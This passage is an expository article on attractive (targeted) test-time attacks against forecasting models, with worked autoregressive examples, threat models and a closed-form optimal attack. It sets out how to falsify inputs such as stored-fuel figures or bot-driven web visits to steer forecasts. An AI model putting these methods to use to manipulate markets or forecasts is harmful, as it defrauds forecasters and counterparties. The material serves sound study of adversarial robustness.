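# Attractive attacks: pulling a predictor's output toward a chosen target by small changes to its inputs

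## What an attractive attack is

An attractive attack changes the inputs of a trained prediction model, but not the model itself, so that the output comes close to a value the attacker wants. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016) named this kind of attack in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* and worked out how to compute the best one for a common family of forecasting models. Their work belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can tamper with machine-learning systems and how the owners of those systems can respond.

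One example comes from the natural gas market. Two traders agree today on a price for gas a week from now. After the week, the seller pays the buyer the market price minus the agreed price for each unit of gas, or the buyer pays the seller if the difference is negative. The buyer therefore wants a low agreed price, which the seller will accept only if they expect gas to be cheap. Suppose the seller's forecasting model uses recent figures for stored fuel, and the buyer supplies some of them. By overstating the fuel in storage, the buyer might lower the seller's forecast from 4.00 dollars to 3.80, and the agreed price with it. The seller would not believe a forecast of 1 dollar, so the buyer wants a particular wrong forecast rather than the lowest possible one.

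Regulators have encountered the motive and method of an attractive attack in practice. In November 2007 the US futures regulator, the CFTC, announced that five current and former Coral Energy traders had settled charges of false reporting and attempted manipulation, with a penalty of 1 million dollars (CFTC, 2007). According to the complaint, the traders sent dozens of knowingly inaccurate trade reports to publishers of monthly gas price indexes between October 2001 and June 2002, and regularly circulated an e-mail on how to report prices to benefit their own positions. This was close to an attractive attack but not quite one, because a price index summarises reported trades and is not a trained forecasting model.

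### The general definition

A *predictor* is a fixed function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into an output $f(x)$. Its owner, the *forecaster* or defender, trained it earlier on other data. An input on which $f$ now runs is a *test input*. Usually $x$ is a list of numbers, such as the last five daily prices, and $f(x)$ may be a list too, such as forecasts for the next seven days. The attacker adds a *perturbation* $\delta$ to the input, so the predictor receives $x + \delta$ and returns $f(x + \delta)$. The forecaster never sees the original $x$ and therefore cannot subtract the perturbation.

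The attacker's *target* $t$ is the output the attacker wants. The *loss* measures how far the actual output lies from $t$; it is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. *Effort* is what the perturbation costs the attacker, for instance in money or lost business, and it is never negative. Finally, the *feasible set* $A$ contains every perturbation open to the attacker. A trader who can overstate stocks by up to five units but cannot understate them has a feasible set that runs from 0 to 5. The attractive attack is the perturbation

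$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta \in A} \; \big[\, \text{loss}(f(x+\delta),\, t) + \text{effort}(\delta) \,\big].$$

Alfeld and colleagues defined the attractive attack for linear forecasting models in 2016. *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2017) defines it for any predictor.

The attacker minimises the sum of the output's distance from the target and a penalty for changing the inputs. The best attack therefore often stops short of a target it could reach, because beyond some point moving closer adds more to the penalty than it takes off the distance. If leaving the inputs unchanged is allowed and carries no penalty, the best attack never leaves the attacker worse off than not attacking.

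The definition also assumes a strong attacker, who knows $f$ and sees all of $x$ before choosing $\delta$. This fits someone who restates past figures. Alfeld and colleagues point out that an attacker who must falsify each day's value before seeing the next day's is weaker, and can at best match the strong attacker's result. Assuming a strong attacker is therefore useful for measuring how far a predictor can move, because the result also bounds what weaker attackers can do.

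### Autoregressive models and the One Week example

An *autoregressive (AR) model* of order $d$ predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of the last $d$ values, sometimes with a constant added. To predict further ahead, a forecaster can apply the model recursively, treating each forecast as an observation when computing the next one. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011) describes this as the oldest and most intuitive strategy, but notes that errors in early forecasts carry forward into later ones. A false input affects later forecasts in the same way.

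The running example in the 2016 paper, "One Week", is an AR model of order 2. It puts a weight of 0.5 on the latest value and −0.6 on the value before that. The forecaster has the values for Monday and Tuesday and wants forecasts for the rest of the working week. If Monday is 1 and Tuesday is 2, the forecasts are:

- Wednesday: 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4
- Thursday: 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 = −1
- Friday: 0.5 × (−1) − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.74

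(The negative numbers make sense if the series records deviations from an average, which is how the same paper treats gas prices.)

Thursday's forecast depends on Wednesday's, but Wednesday's is itself a weighted sum of Monday and Tuesday. Substituting one into the other gives

$$\text{Thu} = 0.5\,(-0.6\,\text{Mon} + 0.5\,\text{Tue}) - 0.6\,\text{Tue} = -0.3\,\text{Mon} - 0.35\,\text{Tue}.$$

The same step for Friday gives 0.21 Mon − 0.475 Tue. So all three forecasts are weighted sums of the two inputs, and a single matrix $M$ holds the weights:

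$$f(x) = Mx, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 & 0.5 \\ -0.3 & -0.35 \\ 0.21 & -0.475 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Mx = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ -1 \\ -0.74 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A predictor of this form is a *linear predictor*. For longer models nobody has to substitute by hand. Alfeld and colleagues build a one-step matrix $S$ that drops the oldest value from a window of the series and appends the next forecast, and a matrix $Z$ that pads the inputs with zeros to the length of the window. Applying $S$ once for each of the $h$ days ahead gives $M = S^{h}Z$. In the One Week example, $h = 3$ and

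$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -0.6 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A forecaster can instead fit a separate model for each day ahead, which *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, calls the direct strategy. If all these models are linear in the same inputs, the result still has the form $Mx$, but the forecaster fits each row of $M$ separately. In the recursive case, two weights determine all six entries.

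For an attacker the convenient property of a linear predictor is that $M(x + \delta) = Mx + M\delta$. The perturbation shifts the forecasts by $M\delta$, whatever the honest inputs were, and a constant term in the model would not alter the shift. Each column of $M$ is the effect of raising one day's value by 1. Monday's value does not appear in the formula for Thursday at all, yet the entry for it is −0.3, because Monday affects Wednesday's forecast and Wednesday's forecast feeds Thursday's. Here is what two simple lies do to the week:

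| Forecast | Honest inputs (1, 2) | Monday lowered by 1 | Tuesday raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Thursday | −1 | −0.7 | −1.35 |
| Friday | −0.74 | −0.95 | −1.215 |

An attacker can learn $M$ quite easily in this setting. Suppose the attacker sees the three honest forecasts, knows that Tuesday's value was 2 and knows that the model has order 2. Let $a$ be the unknown weight on the latest value and $b$ the unknown weight on the one before. Thursday's forecast gives $0.4a + 2b = -1$ and Friday's gives $-a + 0.4b = -0.74$. The only solution is $a = 0.5$, $b = -0.6$, and the attacker can then work out Monday's value from Wednesday's forecast. Alfeld and colleagues regard this as a particular weakness of recursive forecasting with linear models. Full knowledge of the model is therefore a less extreme assumption here than it may sound, although published forecasts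 are usually rounded, so a real attacker would recover the weights only approximately.

### Repulsive attacks

A *repulsive attack* has no target. The attacker picks the feasible perturbation that drives the output as far as possible from the honest prediction:

$$\max_{\delta \in A} \; \lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x) \rVert .$$

Attractive and repulsive attackers can choose different changes to the same inputs. Suppose an attacker can change one day's value in the One Week example by at most 1. An attractive attacker who wants a Wednesday forecast of 1, and does not care about the other days, does best by lowering Monday, which hits the target exactly. A repulsive attacker who wants to maximize the sum of squared shifts over all three days would change Tuesday instead, for a total of about 0.60 against 0.49 for Monday. Raising and lowering Tuesday work equally well, since only the distance counts.

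A repulsive attack also shows the furthest that any attacker with the same feasible set can move the output, whatever the target. This is useful to a defender who does not know what the attacker wants, but it does not show whether a given target is within reach. A repulsive attack can be much harder to compute than an attractive one. With a linear predictor and squared loss, the attractive attack minimises a bowl-shaped function, for which standard methods work well. The repulsive attack maximises such a function, and in their 2017 paper Alfeld and colleagues note that this is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. Separate upper and lower limits on each entry of $\delta$ are enough to make the problem NP-hard.

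### Poisoning and evasion

The term "data poisoning" in the 2016 paper's title is likely to mislead a reader today. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, uses "poisoning" only for attacks at the training stage, when an attacker inserts or modifies training data or tampers with the model itself. Alfeld and colleagues altered only test inputs. A year later they still counted attacks on training data and on test inputs as data poisoning, but they used the term "test-set attacks" in the title.

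In the One Week example, a test-time attack changes the inputs 1 and 2 and leaves the weights at 0.5 and −0.6. A training-time attack changes the historical series from which the forecaster estimates the weights, so it affects every later forecast. It is also a harder problem for the attacker. Vorobeychik (2023), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, writes it as a two-level optimisation: the attacker chooses a dataset, the learning algorithm finds the parameters that fit it best, and the attacker's gain depends on those parameters. The attacker therefore has to retrain the model to try each candidate dataset, but only has to run $f$ once to try a perturbation of a test input.

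In time series forecasting, a false input can later become false training data. A false price for Tuesday distorts this week's forecast, and if the forecaster refits the model on the same series next month, it also distorts the weights. The definition of an attractive attack covers only the first effect, so a measurement based on it may understate the harm to a forecaster who refits often.

NIST calls an attack on the inputs of a deployed model *evasion* and defines it in terms of classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. The classic example is a spammer who rewords a message until the filter lets it through. Alfeld and colleagues drew the parallel with forecasting, where the past values correspond to the spammer's original message. But an attack on a forecast can partly succeed, because a forecast moves by degrees, often over several days at once, while a message either gets through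 or doesn't. The attack's success therefore has to be measured by how far the forecast is from the target.

Attacks on classifiers are usually divided into targeted and untargeted ones. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* that this division does not simply carry over to continuous outputs, and they add a third category, the semi-targeted attack. An untargeted attack makes the forecast as wrong as possible, and a targeted attack brings it as close as possible to a series the attacker has chosen. A semi-targeted attack makes the forecast as wrong as possible within bounds, for example with every value between 0.5 and 0.7. The bounds help the attacker avoid a forecast so extreme that the forecaster notices.

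### "Targeted attack", the usual name today

Heinrich and colleagues use the name "targeted attack" for an attractive attack without the effort term, and most authors now do the same. Vorobeychik applies the name to the same minimisation with a limit on the cost of $\delta$, and adds that the cost can instead be combined with the loss in a weighted sum, as in the 2016 paper. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tests large pretrained forecasting models, and *Fre-CW* (2025), which presents an attack on time series forecasts, also use "targeted" in this sense.

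There are exceptions. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) covers attacks that shift a regression model's expected output toward a chosen value. These are attractive attacks, though the paper calls them evasion. By contrast, "targeted poisoning" in NIST's taxonomy is a training-time attack aimed at the model's behaviour on a few chosen samples.

Researchers use "untargeted" for attacks that maximise different distances. Heinrich and colleagues and Vorobeychik maximise the distance from the true value. Zhang and colleagues maximise the distance from the model's own honest forecast, because nobody knows the true future value when the attack takes place. Their version matches the repulsive attack. The two measures can disagree about whether an attack did any harm. Suppose that Wednesday's true value in the One Week example turns out to be 1. Lowering Monday by 1 moves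 Wednesday's forecast from 0.4 to 1.0. The new forecast is 0.6 away from the honest one, but it equals the true value, so by the first measure the attacker has corrected the forecast.

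## Describing the attacker: target, loss, effort and limits

Computing an attractive attack requires specifying the target, the loss, the effort and the feasible set, as well as how much the attacker knows. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of adversarial machine learning, groups much the same decisions under goal, knowledge and capability. The result depends heavily on these choices. In the One Week example, one attacker can remove most of the distance to a target, while another with the same target can remove none of it.

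### Achievable targets and disappointment

The One Week attacker has two numbers to adjust, Monday and Tuesday, and three forecasts to steer. Free choice of the two inputs is enough to produce any pair of forecasts for Wednesday and Thursday. Friday's forecast then follows from the model:

$$\text{Fri} = 0.5\,\text{Thu} - 0.6\,\text{Wed}.$$

If each possible set of forecasts is a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis per day, the points that satisfy this equation form a plane through the origin. The forecaster can only produce points on that plane. Alfeld and colleagues give (1, 10, 10) as an example of a target off the plane. With 1 on Wednesday and 10 on Thursday, Friday's forecast has to be 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4, so no lie about Monday and Tuesday, however large, will make it 10.

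A target on the plane is *achievable*. For any other target, the attacker can at best reach the closest point on the plane, and the remaining loss is the attacker's *disappointment*. More generally, an AR model of order $d$ that forecasts $h$ days ahead has a $d$-dimensional set of achievable forecasts inside an $h$-dimensional space. If $h$ is no larger than $d$, every target is achievable, provided the weight on the oldest value is not zero. Adding a constant to the model moves the plane without tilting it.

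The running target from here on is $t = (1, 0, 0)$. Since the series records deviations from an average, this attacker wants the forecaster to expect a high value on Wednesday and ordinary values on Thursday and Friday. The honest forecast is (0.4, −1, −0.74), so the squared loss before any attack is

$$(0.4-1)^2 + (-1-0)^2 + (-0.74-0)^2 = 1.9076.$$

The target is not achievable, because a week that starts with 1 and 0 has to continue with −0.6. The squared distance from the target to the plane is

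$$\frac{(0.6 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 0 + 0)^2}{0.6^2 + 0.5^2 + 1^2} = \frac{0.36}{1.61} = 0.2236,$$

and the closest achievable forecast is about (0.776, 0.186, −0.373). An attacker with no limits at all can therefore remove 1.684 of the original loss, or 88%.

The disappointment is worth reporting next to the result of any attack because it separates what the model prevents from what the attacker's own limits prevent. If an attack leaves a loss of 0.25, the attacker has done almost as well as anyone could, even though the forecast still misses the target. But a target with a small disappointment can still require large changes to the inputs. To reach the closest forecast here, the attacker has to lower Monday by 2.01 and Tuesday by 1.66, which are large changes to values of 1 and 2. Alfeld and colleagues saw the same separation when they tried 1,000 random targets on each of four models. The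 disappointments had a similar spread for all four, but an attacker with a daily cap got much closer to the best achievable loss on some models than on others.

### Where the target comes from

An assessor who knows the attacker's motive can take the target from it, as with the gas buyer who wants a forecast of 3.80 dollars. Without a known motive, one option is to draw targets at random, as Alfeld and colleagues did in their synthetic tests. This is easy, but a random series may look nothing like a plausible forecast. Zhang and colleagues start from the honest forecast instead. They argue that attackers often want subtle, systematic deviations that are hard to detect, and that the assessor should be able to adjust their size. If $\hat{y}_\tau$ is the honest forecast for step $\tau$, their target is

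$$t_\tau = a\,\hat{y}_\tau + c(\tau),$$

where $a$ stretches, shrinks or flips the forecast and $c(\tau)$ shifts it by an amount that can vary over time. Their experiments used scaling factors of 0.5 and 2, a flip with $a = -1$, drifts of 0.05 and 0.1 per step, and local shifts in the first or last quarter or half of the forecast period. Here is how such targets would look in the One Week example:

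| Type of target | Settings | Target | Squared loss before attack | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | a = 2, c = 0 | (0.8, −2, −1.48) | 1.708 | 0 |
| Flipping | a = −1, c = 0 | (−0.4, 1, 0.74) | 6.830 | 0 |
| Drifting | a = 1, c = 0.1τ | (0.5, −0.8, −0.44) | 0.140 | 0.042 |
| Local shift | a = 1, c = 0.5 on Friday only | (0.4, −1, −0.24) | 0.250 | 0.155 |

Scaled and flipped targets are always achievable when the predictor is linear and has no constant, since multiplying every input by $a$ multiplies every forecast by $a$. The other two types can lie outside the plane of forecasts the predictor can produce. In this example, the attack cannot remove 30% of the initial loss for the drift and 62% for the local shift, because Friday's forecast cannot change while Wednesday's and Thursday's stay the same. Zhang and colleagues also found local targets harder to hit on large nonlinear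 models. The initial losses differ by a factor of almost 50, so raw losses after the attack are of little use for comparing types of target.

### The loss and the weight matrix

An attacker may care about some days more than others. Alfeld and colleagues express this with a weight matrix $W$. If $v = f(x+\delta) - t$ is the list of errors relative to the target, the loss is

$$v^{\top} W v.$$

When $W$ has weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the loss is $w_1v_1^2 + w_2v_2^2 + w_3v_3^2$. The running example uses a weight of 1 for each day. If the attacker does not care about a day, its weight is 0, and forecasts other than the target can also have zero loss. Entries off the diagonal multiply the products of errors from different days. For instance, if every entry is 1, the loss is the square of the summed errors, which suits an attacker who cares only about the week's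 total.

The 2016 paper contains an error that could mislead someone who copies its settings. It gives diagonal weights of 1, 1 and √2 to make Friday count twice as much as the other days, but under the formula above, Friday counts only 1.41 times as much. The last weight should be 2. (√2 would be right if the formula multiplied the errors by $W$ before squaring them.) For the honest forecast and the running target, the loss is 2.134 with √2 and 2.455 with 2. The paper's natural gas experiment has a similar problem. The attacker wants price spikes on the fifth and tenth days and gives the other days a tenth of the weight, but the printed matrix puts the full weights on the first and tenth days, probably because of a numbering mistake.

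"Twice as much" can mean two things. A weight of 2 doubles the penalty for the same error, but an attacker who finds an error of 1 on Friday as bad as an error of 2 on Wednesday needs a weight of 4. The weights also change which achievable forecast is closest. If Friday's weight is 2, the closest forecast to (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.676, 0.270, −0.270), with a smaller error on Friday and larger errors on the other days, and the disappointment rises to 0.3243.

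Squared error is convenient because standard methods can solve the resulting problems, and forecasters often judge their own forecasts by it. But it penalises one large error more than several small ones with the same sum, which may not match the attacker's interests. Alfeld and colleagues mention two other common forecasting measures, the sum of absolute errors and the largest single error. Between the honest forecast and the running target, the sum is 2.34 and the largest error is 1. The sum seems the better choice for an attacker who loses a fixed amount of money for each unit by which the forecast misses the target.

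None of these measures fits an attacker who only needs the forecast to cross a threshold. For example, a forecaster may buy fuel whenever the forecast price exceeds 4 dollars. The attacker then needs just enough perturbation to cross that threshold, which is how *Fre-CW* describes attacks on classifiers. A loss that drops to zero beyond the threshold describes this aim better than distance from a point.

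### Three attackers with different limits

Alfeld and colleagues work through three cases in the 2016 paper.

The first attacker uses a botnet, a collection of hijacked computers, to fake visits to a website. A forecaster uses the daily number of visits to decide where to place advertisements. The botnet can create at most $\beta$ fake visits a day and cannot remove real ones, so $0 \le \delta_i \le \beta$ for every day $i$.

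A commodity holder has a stock of $\beta$ units and can use it to inflate past figures, but not to deflate them. The change on each day therefore satisfies $\delta_i \ge 0$, and the limit now applies to the sum, $\sum_i \delta_i \le \beta$. Unlike the botnet's owner, this attacker can use the whole stock on the most useful day.

The third attacker runs a paper mill and wants to influence a forecast of electricity use. The mill can use more power by turning on heaters, or less by cutting production, and either choice costs money. There is no fixed limit, but there is an effort term:

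$$\text{effort}(\delta) = \lambda\, \delta^{\top} H \delta.$$

The matrix $H$ sets the relative effort of changing the values on different days, and $\lambda$ weights that effort against the loss. If $H$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the effort is $\lambda$ times the sum of squared changes, so doubling a change quadruples the effort it takes. Alfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the effort in a real attack may be much more complicated, and for simplicity they assume that raising consumption takes as much effort as lowering it.

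These limits matter for the running target, (1, 0, 0). Suppose all three attackers want that forecast from the One Week forecaster. The botnet's owner and the commodity holder can only raise values, and no combination of increases reduces the squared loss, whatever their budgets. Raising Monday by 1 increases the loss from 1.91 to 3.41, and raising Tuesday by 1 increases it to 3.31. The mill can lower both days. But with $\lambda = 1$ and changes to both days weighted equally, reaching the closest achievable forecast would take 6.82 in effort and reduce the loss by only 1.68, so the mill's best attack is much smaller.

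### When to use a cap and when to use a cost

A cap fits best when something physical or institutional limits the attacker, such as the size of a botnet, the stock in a warehouse or an automatic check that rejects large changes. A cap is also easier to choose than a cost if the assessor only wants to know how far a predictor's output can move, because the assessor does not have to decide how many dollars a unit of loss is worth. A cost fits better when the attacker can always do more by paying more.

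For a linear predictor with squared loss, each value of $\lambda$ gives the same attack as some cap on the same quadratic measure of effort, but which cap depends on the inputs and the target. If the honest forecast is twice as far from the target in the same direction, the mill's best attack at a fixed $\lambda$ is twice as large, while an attacker already at a cap stays there. An assessor averaging over many days of data therefore has to choose between the two descriptions, even though they can be matched on any single day.

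Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue for limiting the attacker by cost. They study classifiers that work on tables of mixed data, such as fraud detectors. Most research on images limits the attacker to changes too small to notice, but it is unclear what this would mean for a transaction. Changing the amount from 200 to 201 dollars may be hard to notice, but a fraudster would much rather get 2,000 dollars past the detector. They therefore assign each change a cost, which can differ between increases and decreases, and let the attacker proceed only if the gain exceeds the cost by some margin. They suggest reducing the gain by the expected loss from being caught.

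The same reasoning can be used to set $\lambda$ for a forecast. If each unit of loss costs the attacker 1,000 dollars and each unit of squared change costs 50, then $\lambda = 0.05$. The defender will rarely know these figures exactly, but Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound on the attacker's costs is enough, since a system that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. With caps, it is safer to set $\beta$ too high than too low.

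Describing the attacker's limits sometimes takes more than one number. Zhang and colleagues limit both the share of time steps that the attacker may change and the size of each change. They make the size limit proportional to the variance of the input series, so that it adapts to series of different scales. This is an odd choice because variance, unlike standard deviation, has squared units. Converting a price series from dollars to cents would make the limit 100 times looser relative to the prices, unless the assessor first puts all series on a common scale.

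Another limit applies when the assessor tests many forecasts from one series, because the forecasts share inputs. Tuesday's value, for example, is an input to the forecasts made on both Tuesday and Wednesday evenings. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, note that existing attacks treat each forecast separately, so they may add 0.3 to Tuesday's value in one forecast and subtract 0.2 from it in the next. Nobody can make both changes to a shared historical record. Su, Bao and Zhang therefore require a single perturbation for each date across all the forecasts that use it. Without this requirement, an average over overlapping forecasts overstates what one attacker could do.

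### How much the attacker knows

The exact attack requires the model and the honest inputs, and many researchers object that real attackers have neither. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, cite abundant evidence that attackers use simple tactics. A gradient describes how the output responds to a small change in each input; for a linear predictor it is the matrix $M$. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same objection for network intrusion detection systems, which are not designed for outsiders to query. In forecasting, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, call access to the full history unrealistic, because companies keep it in secure systems and an attacker on live data cannot wait for all of it to arrive. Their attacker sees only a recent window and changes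 a fraction of the time steps, but still has white-box access to the model.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports how common such access is, based on a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% said that outsiders could both access the model and submit inputs to it, the conditions for a white-box attack. A larger share, 34.6%, said that outsiders could at least submit inputs, and 49.1% said that outputs were freely available. These figures are probably a poor guide to forecasters in particular, since only 4.8% of the participants' companies were in finance and insurance. They also cover only access by outsiders, and an attacker who supplies the forecaster's data may have a closer relationship with the forecaster than an outsider does.

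The usual reason for assuming an attacker with full knowledge is that it gives an upper bound on the damage. Biggio and Roli recommend it for worst-case evaluation, and Alfeld and colleagues assume in their 2017 paper that the forecaster publishes both the model and the chosen defence, so that security never depends on secrecy. The argument is good for linear predictors, where the assessor can compute the best attack exactly, but weaker for neural networks, where the assessor has to search for an attack and may miss the best one. A defender deciding where to spend money also needs to know which attacks are likely and what they cost, which an upper bound doesn't show. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore call for precise, cost-driven descriptions of the attacker.

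For recursive AR forecasts, an attacker with partial knowledge can do almost as well as one with full knowledge. In the One Week example, an attacker who knows Tuesday's value can recover both weights, 0.5 and −0.6, from the three published forecasts by solving two equations. If the forecaster rounds the forecasts to one decimal place and publishes 0.4, −1.0 and −0.7, the attacker estimates the weights as 0.463 and −0.593, and Monday's value as 0.89 instead of 1. An unlimited attack based on these estimates leaves a loss of 0.2267, compared with 0.2236 under full knowledge.

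The trick fails if the values for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday form a geometric sequence, such as 4, 2, 1, because the two equations then carry the same information. It also fails if the forecaster fits a separate model for each day ahead, because $M$ has six unrelated entries, which three forecasts cannot determine. In that case the attacker would need forecasts from at least two weeks and the inputs behind them. Without these, an attacker with access to similar data could still train a substitute model and plan the attack on that, which Biggio and Roli class as limited knowledge. Running the assessment once with the true model and once with such a substitute shows how much protection secrecy provides.

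## The exact attack on a linear predictor when effort has a quadratic cost

If the predictor is linear, the loss is squared error, and effort grows with the square of the changes, then the attacker can compute the best attack from a formula instead of searching for it. The formula is easiest to understand when the predictor returns a single number.

### A single output

Let the predictor be $w^{\top}x$, where $w$ lists the weights it puts on the inputs (the loss matrix $W$ is something else). The attacker minimises

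$$(w^{\top}(x+\delta) - t)^2 + \lambda |\delta|^2,$$

where $|\delta|^2$ is the sum of the squared changes. Suppose the attacker has already decided to move the prediction by some amount $p$. Many perturbations would do this, and the cheapest changes each input in proportion to its weight: $\delta = p\,w/|w|^2$, which takes $\lambda p^2/|w|^2$ in effort. If $g = t - w^{\top}x$ is the gap between the honest prediction and the target, the attacker only has to choose the $p$ that minimises

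$$(g-p)^2 + \frac{\lambda p^2}{|w|^2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p = \frac{a}{1+a}\, g, \qquad a = \frac{|w|^2}{\lambda}, \qquad w^{\top}(x+\delta) = \frac{w^{\top}x + a\,t}{1+a}.$$

The attacked prediction is therefore a weighted average of the honest prediction and the target, with weight $a/(1+a)$ on the target. Here $a$ measures the predictor's sensitivity relative to the cost of changing its inputs.

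For example, let $w = (3, 4)$ and $\lambda = 25$, with an honest prediction of 10 and a target of 20. Then $|w|^2 = 25$ and $a = 1$, so the attack closes half the gap. The perturbation is $\delta = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the prediction becomes 15. The loss falls from 100 to 25 and the effort is 25, so the sum the attacker minimizes falls from 100 to 50. Changing only the second input to get the same prediction would take a change of 1.25 and an effort of about 39.

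Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, use this weighted average to train predictors in anticipation of attacks. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, start from the same expression. The expression is convenient because it replaces the attacker's optimisation problem with a fraction.

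### Several outputs

With several outputs, the gap is a list, $g = t - Mx$. Since $M(x+\delta) - t = M\delta - g$, the attacker minimises

$$J(\delta) = (M\delta - g)^{\top} W (M\delta - g) + \lambda\,\delta^{\top}H\delta.$$

Both $W$ and $H$ are symmetric, and neither the loss nor the effort can be negative. Multiplying out gives

$$J(\delta) = \delta^{\top}(M^{\top}WM + \lambda H)\,\delta \;-\; 2\,\delta^{\top}M^{\top}Wg \;+\; g^{\top}Wg.$$

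The last term does not depend on $\delta$. The gradient of the other two is $2(M^{\top}WM + \lambda H)\delta - 2M^{\top}Wg$, and setting it to zero leaves a system of linear equations:

$$(M^{\top}WM + \lambda H)\,\delta = M^{\top}Wg.$$

If the matrix on the left has an inverse, the best attack is

$$\delta = (M^{\top}WM + \lambda H)^{-1} M^{\top}W (t - Mx).$$

This is a minimum, not a maximum or a saddle point, because $J$ curves upward or stays flat in every direction.

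The inverse exists if every nonzero perturbation either takes effort or shifts a forecast the attacker cares about. A positive $\lambda$ and an $H$ that assigns positive effort to every nonzero change are enough. Alfeld and colleagues only require that $H$ never assigns negative effort, so their setting includes attackers who can make some changes without effort, and the inverse may then not exist. Suppose a shop can move reported sales from Monday to Tuesday without effort, and the forecaster only uses the sum of the two days. Moving sales then changes neither the loss nor the effort, so the shop has infinitely many best attacks. The linear equations still have solutions in such cases, and all of them are equally good for the attacker.

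Numerical analysts call this minimisation Tikhonov regularisation, and statisticians call it ridge regression. They use it to recover an unknown input from a noisy output, with a penalty that stops the noise from producing extreme estimates. Here $\delta$ is the unknown input and the gap is the output, so their results carry over. For example, *Optimal Regularization Parameters for General-Form Tikhonov Regularization* (Chung, Español and Nguyen, 2014) gives the same condition for a unique solution.

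The matrix that multiplies the gap doesn't depend on $x$ or $t$, so an assessor testing 1,000 targets on 200 days of data can compute it once and multiply each gap by it. For a predictor with thousands of inputs, factorising $M^{\top}WM + \lambda H$ and solving the equations is better than computing the inverse. For a system of the same form, Wei and colleagues estimate that computing an explicit inverse takes roughly three times as much work as the factorisation and is less accurate numerically.

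The outputs can belong to different forecasters. Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, derive the formula for an attacker who feeds the same false inputs to several linear models and wants them all to predict the same value. Each model is then a row of $M$. If $n$ forecasters use identical weights $w$, the same false data benefits the attacker $n$ times as much for the same effort, so $a$ becomes $n|w|^2/\lambda$. With two copies of the forecaster in the example above, both predictions move from 10 to 16.7, compared with 15 for one. This suggests that data used by many forecasters is more attractive to falsify than data used by one, even if each forecaster's model is no more sensitive.

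### The One Week forecaster with λ = 0.5

The running target is $t = (1, 0, 0)$ and the honest forecast is $(0.4, -1, -0.74)$, so the gap is $(0.6, 1, 0.74)$. With equal weights on all days, equal costs for both inputs and $\lambda = 0.5$, the equations are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9941 & -0.2948 \\ -0.2948 & 1.0981 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \delta_{\text{Mon}} \\ \delta_{\text{Tue}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5046 \\ -0.4015 \end{pmatrix},$$

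and the solution is $\delta \approx (-0.669, -0.545)$. The attacker reports 0.331 for Monday instead of 1, and 1.455 for Tuesday instead of 2. The forecast becomes $(0.529, -0.608, -0.622)$. The loss falls from 1.908 to 0.978 at an effort of 0.373, so the attacker is better off by 0.557.

The formula also shows how an attacker responds when one input becomes harder to falsify. Suppose the forecaster starts checking Tuesday's figure more carefully, which makes changes to it four times as costly, so $H$ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal. The best attack becomes $(-0.573, -0.220)$ and leaves a loss of 1.270. The attacker cuts the change to Tuesday by more than half, but also changes Monday less, even though the cost of changing Monday is the same. Lowering both figures raises Thursday's forecast, while their effects on Wednesday and Friday partly cancel, so lowering Monday is worth less when the attacker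 lowers Tuesday by less. With other models or targets, an attacker might shift effort to the unchecked day instead.

### Two errors in the printed formulas

Alfeld and colleagues give this solution in their 2016 paper with $2\lambda H$ in place of $\lambda H$. The loss expands to $\delta^{\top}Q\delta + 2c^{\top}\delta$ plus a constant, where $Q = M^{\top}WM$ and $c = -M^{\top}Wg$. To match the standard form for quadratic problems, they write it as $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}Q\delta + c^{\top}\delta$, which is half as large. Halving the loss on its own doesn't move its minimum, but they then add the full effort to the halved loss, which has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$.

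The printed solution is correct for that last expression, but not for the sum of loss and effort that the paper begins with. Using the printed formula with a $\lambda$ set from an attacker's real costs will therefore underestimate the attack. In the One Week example, entering $\lambda = 0.5$ gives $(-0.402, -0.325)$, which is the best attack for $\lambda = 1$ and leaves a loss of 1.307 instead of 0.978. Dropping the 2 corrects the formula. The error doesn't affect the paper's own results, since all its experiments use hard limits and no effort term.

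The other error is in the general form of the one-step matrix $S$, which moves the window of values forward by a day. The paper prints

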